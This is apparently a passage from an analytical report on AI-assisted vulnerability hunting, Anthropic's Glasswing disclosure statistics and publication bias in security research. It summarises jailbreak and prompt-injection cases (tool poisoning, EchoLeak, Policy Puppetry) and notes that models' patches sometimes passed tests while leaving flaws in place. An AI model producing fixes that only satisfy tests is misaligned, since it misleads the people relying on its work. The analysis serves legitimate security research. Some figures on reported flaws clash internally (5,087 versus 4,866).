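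Attackers have exploited a steady share of disclosed flaws, about 1.4%. VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws credited to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a research project at Berkeley and found attacks on 14, or 1.3%, according to the bug bounty platform YesWeHack. A steady share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws still doubles when the number disclosed doubles. Google's stricter count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

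#### Project Glasswing's backlog

Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, has two parts. Partner companies use the Mythos models on their own software, and Anthropic also scans open-source projects. For the open-source part, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood like this:

1. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws.
2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.
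3. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of them. The other 3,225 went straight to maintainers and may include false alarms.
4. Maintainers had released fixes for 629.

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, when Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 97.

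VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker account, with only 217 fixes, the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer did not reply to Anthropic.

The trend depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck reports just 15 new fixes between early September and November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's count of fixes as 421 in September, and that count rose by 208 over about the same period, so fixing is slow but has not stalled.

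VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, so other people are evidently finding the same flaws while Anthropic's findings are pending. Anthropic counts duplicates, and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix, as valid in its 94.2% figure, which covers only the 17% of findings that somebody has checked.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. VulnCheck connects these reports with Anthropic's new scanning service, which lets maintainers request unchecked findings. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did, calling 91.5% high or critical, compared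 with 51.3% for maintainers.

Part of the delay is on Anthropic's side, as it had sent maintainers fewer than a third of the flaws that the outside firms had confirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to check findings. The same shortage wore out huntr's maintainers, but Anthropic at least pays for some of the checking.

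Glasswing's partners report much larger numbers. They verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and companies often repair their own products without announcing the fixes, so outsiders can't check the total.

#### Proving who was first

Duplicate discoveries make it harder to establish who found a flaw first. According to VulnCheck, the security company Aisle found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

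Anthropic's ledger solves this problem by listing a hash for each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the two match. This lets Anthropic prove that it had the details on a given date without telling attackers which product is affected. A vendor could use the same method to establish priority without a teaser like Badlock's.

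### What is left for vendors

When huntr began its AI bounty, a new CVE record for a path traversal bug was a respectable result. Huntr published 758 records in about three years, while Google counted 10,740 publicly disclosed flaws in August 2026 alone. Finding another bug of a known type in a small AI tool is now weak evidence of a company's skill.

Vendors may still have better access to the strongest tools than independents. Anthropic lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer safeguards, in three tiers. In its test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 attack tasks for users without this access, 46 in the lowest tier, and none in the next tier, which is for professional attack testers. An established company can probably show more easily than a blogger that it needs this access. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom told the CVE Program's July forum that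 the cost of frontier models also keeps some researchers out.

Fixing flaws is the most obvious work left. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws in several ways. They chose complex flaws, and few attempts succeeded fully. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that about 80% of his company's AI-written fixes needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. A bank knows its own code and can test a fix before using it. A vendor that reports a flaw to a volunteer could do the same work and send a tested fix with the report.

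Vulnerabilities that arise from combining legitimate tools, like the one Invariant demonstrated with GitHub's MCP server, remain hard to find with code scanners. Testing for them means setting up the product as a company would use it and trying to get data out. Vendors with access to customers' systems are well placed to do this, and their findings are less likely to duplicate a scanner's.

Detection is another gap, and a company may learn more from a working check for a known flaw than from the announcement of another one. Expel checked whether scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 could identify the main flaws in ten AI products. All three scanners covered all six Langflow flaws, but coverage of the three flaws in Hugging Face's software was 22%, or two of nine possible checks.

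### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main cases, with one typical example where several companies published.

| Case | Was it new? | Can others reproduce it? | Did anyone fix it? | Did attackers use it? | What did the publisher gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| huntr's reports on AI software | New bugs of familiar types | Usually, from the demonstration in each report | About half of the rated flaws | None in CISA's catalogue by June 2026 | Publicity and data for a scanner |
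| Ways around Keras's safe mode | New routes to a known danger | Yes, from published examples | Yes, after several incomplete repairs | No known attacks | Arguments for commercial scanners |
| Tool poisoning | A new route for indirect prompt injection | Yes, Li and Gao did so | No, though hosts can limit it | No confirmed case | A scanner ten days later, then a sale to Snyk |
| Command execution in mcp-remote | A new bug of an old type | Possible with an old version | Yes, in version 0.1.16 | No reported attacks | Publicity for JFrog |
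| EchoLeak | A known method, now without a click | No, because Microsoft changed the service | Yes, for this route | Microsoft knew of none | Wide press coverage before Aim's sale |
| Policy Puppetry | A new mixture of old tricks | Partly, with low success on gpt-oss | No announced fix | HiddenLayer thought so but gave no evidence | Press coverage and a sales argument |
| Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 | New figures for a known weakness | No, Cisco didn't publish enough detail | No known fix | Unknown | Headlines about a 100% success rate |
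| Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 | An inconsistency, but an old kind of jailbreak | Anthropic tested it, but the report wasn't public | Yes, with a stricter classifier | No known case | Nothing obvious, since Amazon's customers lost both models |

Famous cases are not typical ones. Suppose 20 companies attack a new model in its first week and each has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

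1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88, or 88%

If 20 companies attacked a model and each had a one-in-ten chance of success, on average two would succeed and 18 would fail. The two would publish, and the 18 would probably move on to the next model. Readers would learn that the model was broken within days, but not that nine out of ten attempts had failed. FAR.AI, unusually, reported that its program found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested. Academics are also tempted to leave out failures, because a paper about an attack that didn't work is hard to publish.

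The press then selects again, because failed attacks make poor stories and frightening numbers spread furthest, sometimes with errors. The 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers were 92% of the 5,276 valid ones in Glasswing's ledger, but Poireault writes that they were almost 13%. The 13% is their share of all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody had checked.

The best protection against this bias is to publish failures along with successes. VulnCheck could criticise Glasswing in such detail only because Anthropic publishes duplicate and withdrawn findings alongside the confirmed ones. Protect AI's list of flaws Vulnhuntr found doesn't include duplicates or withdrawn findings.
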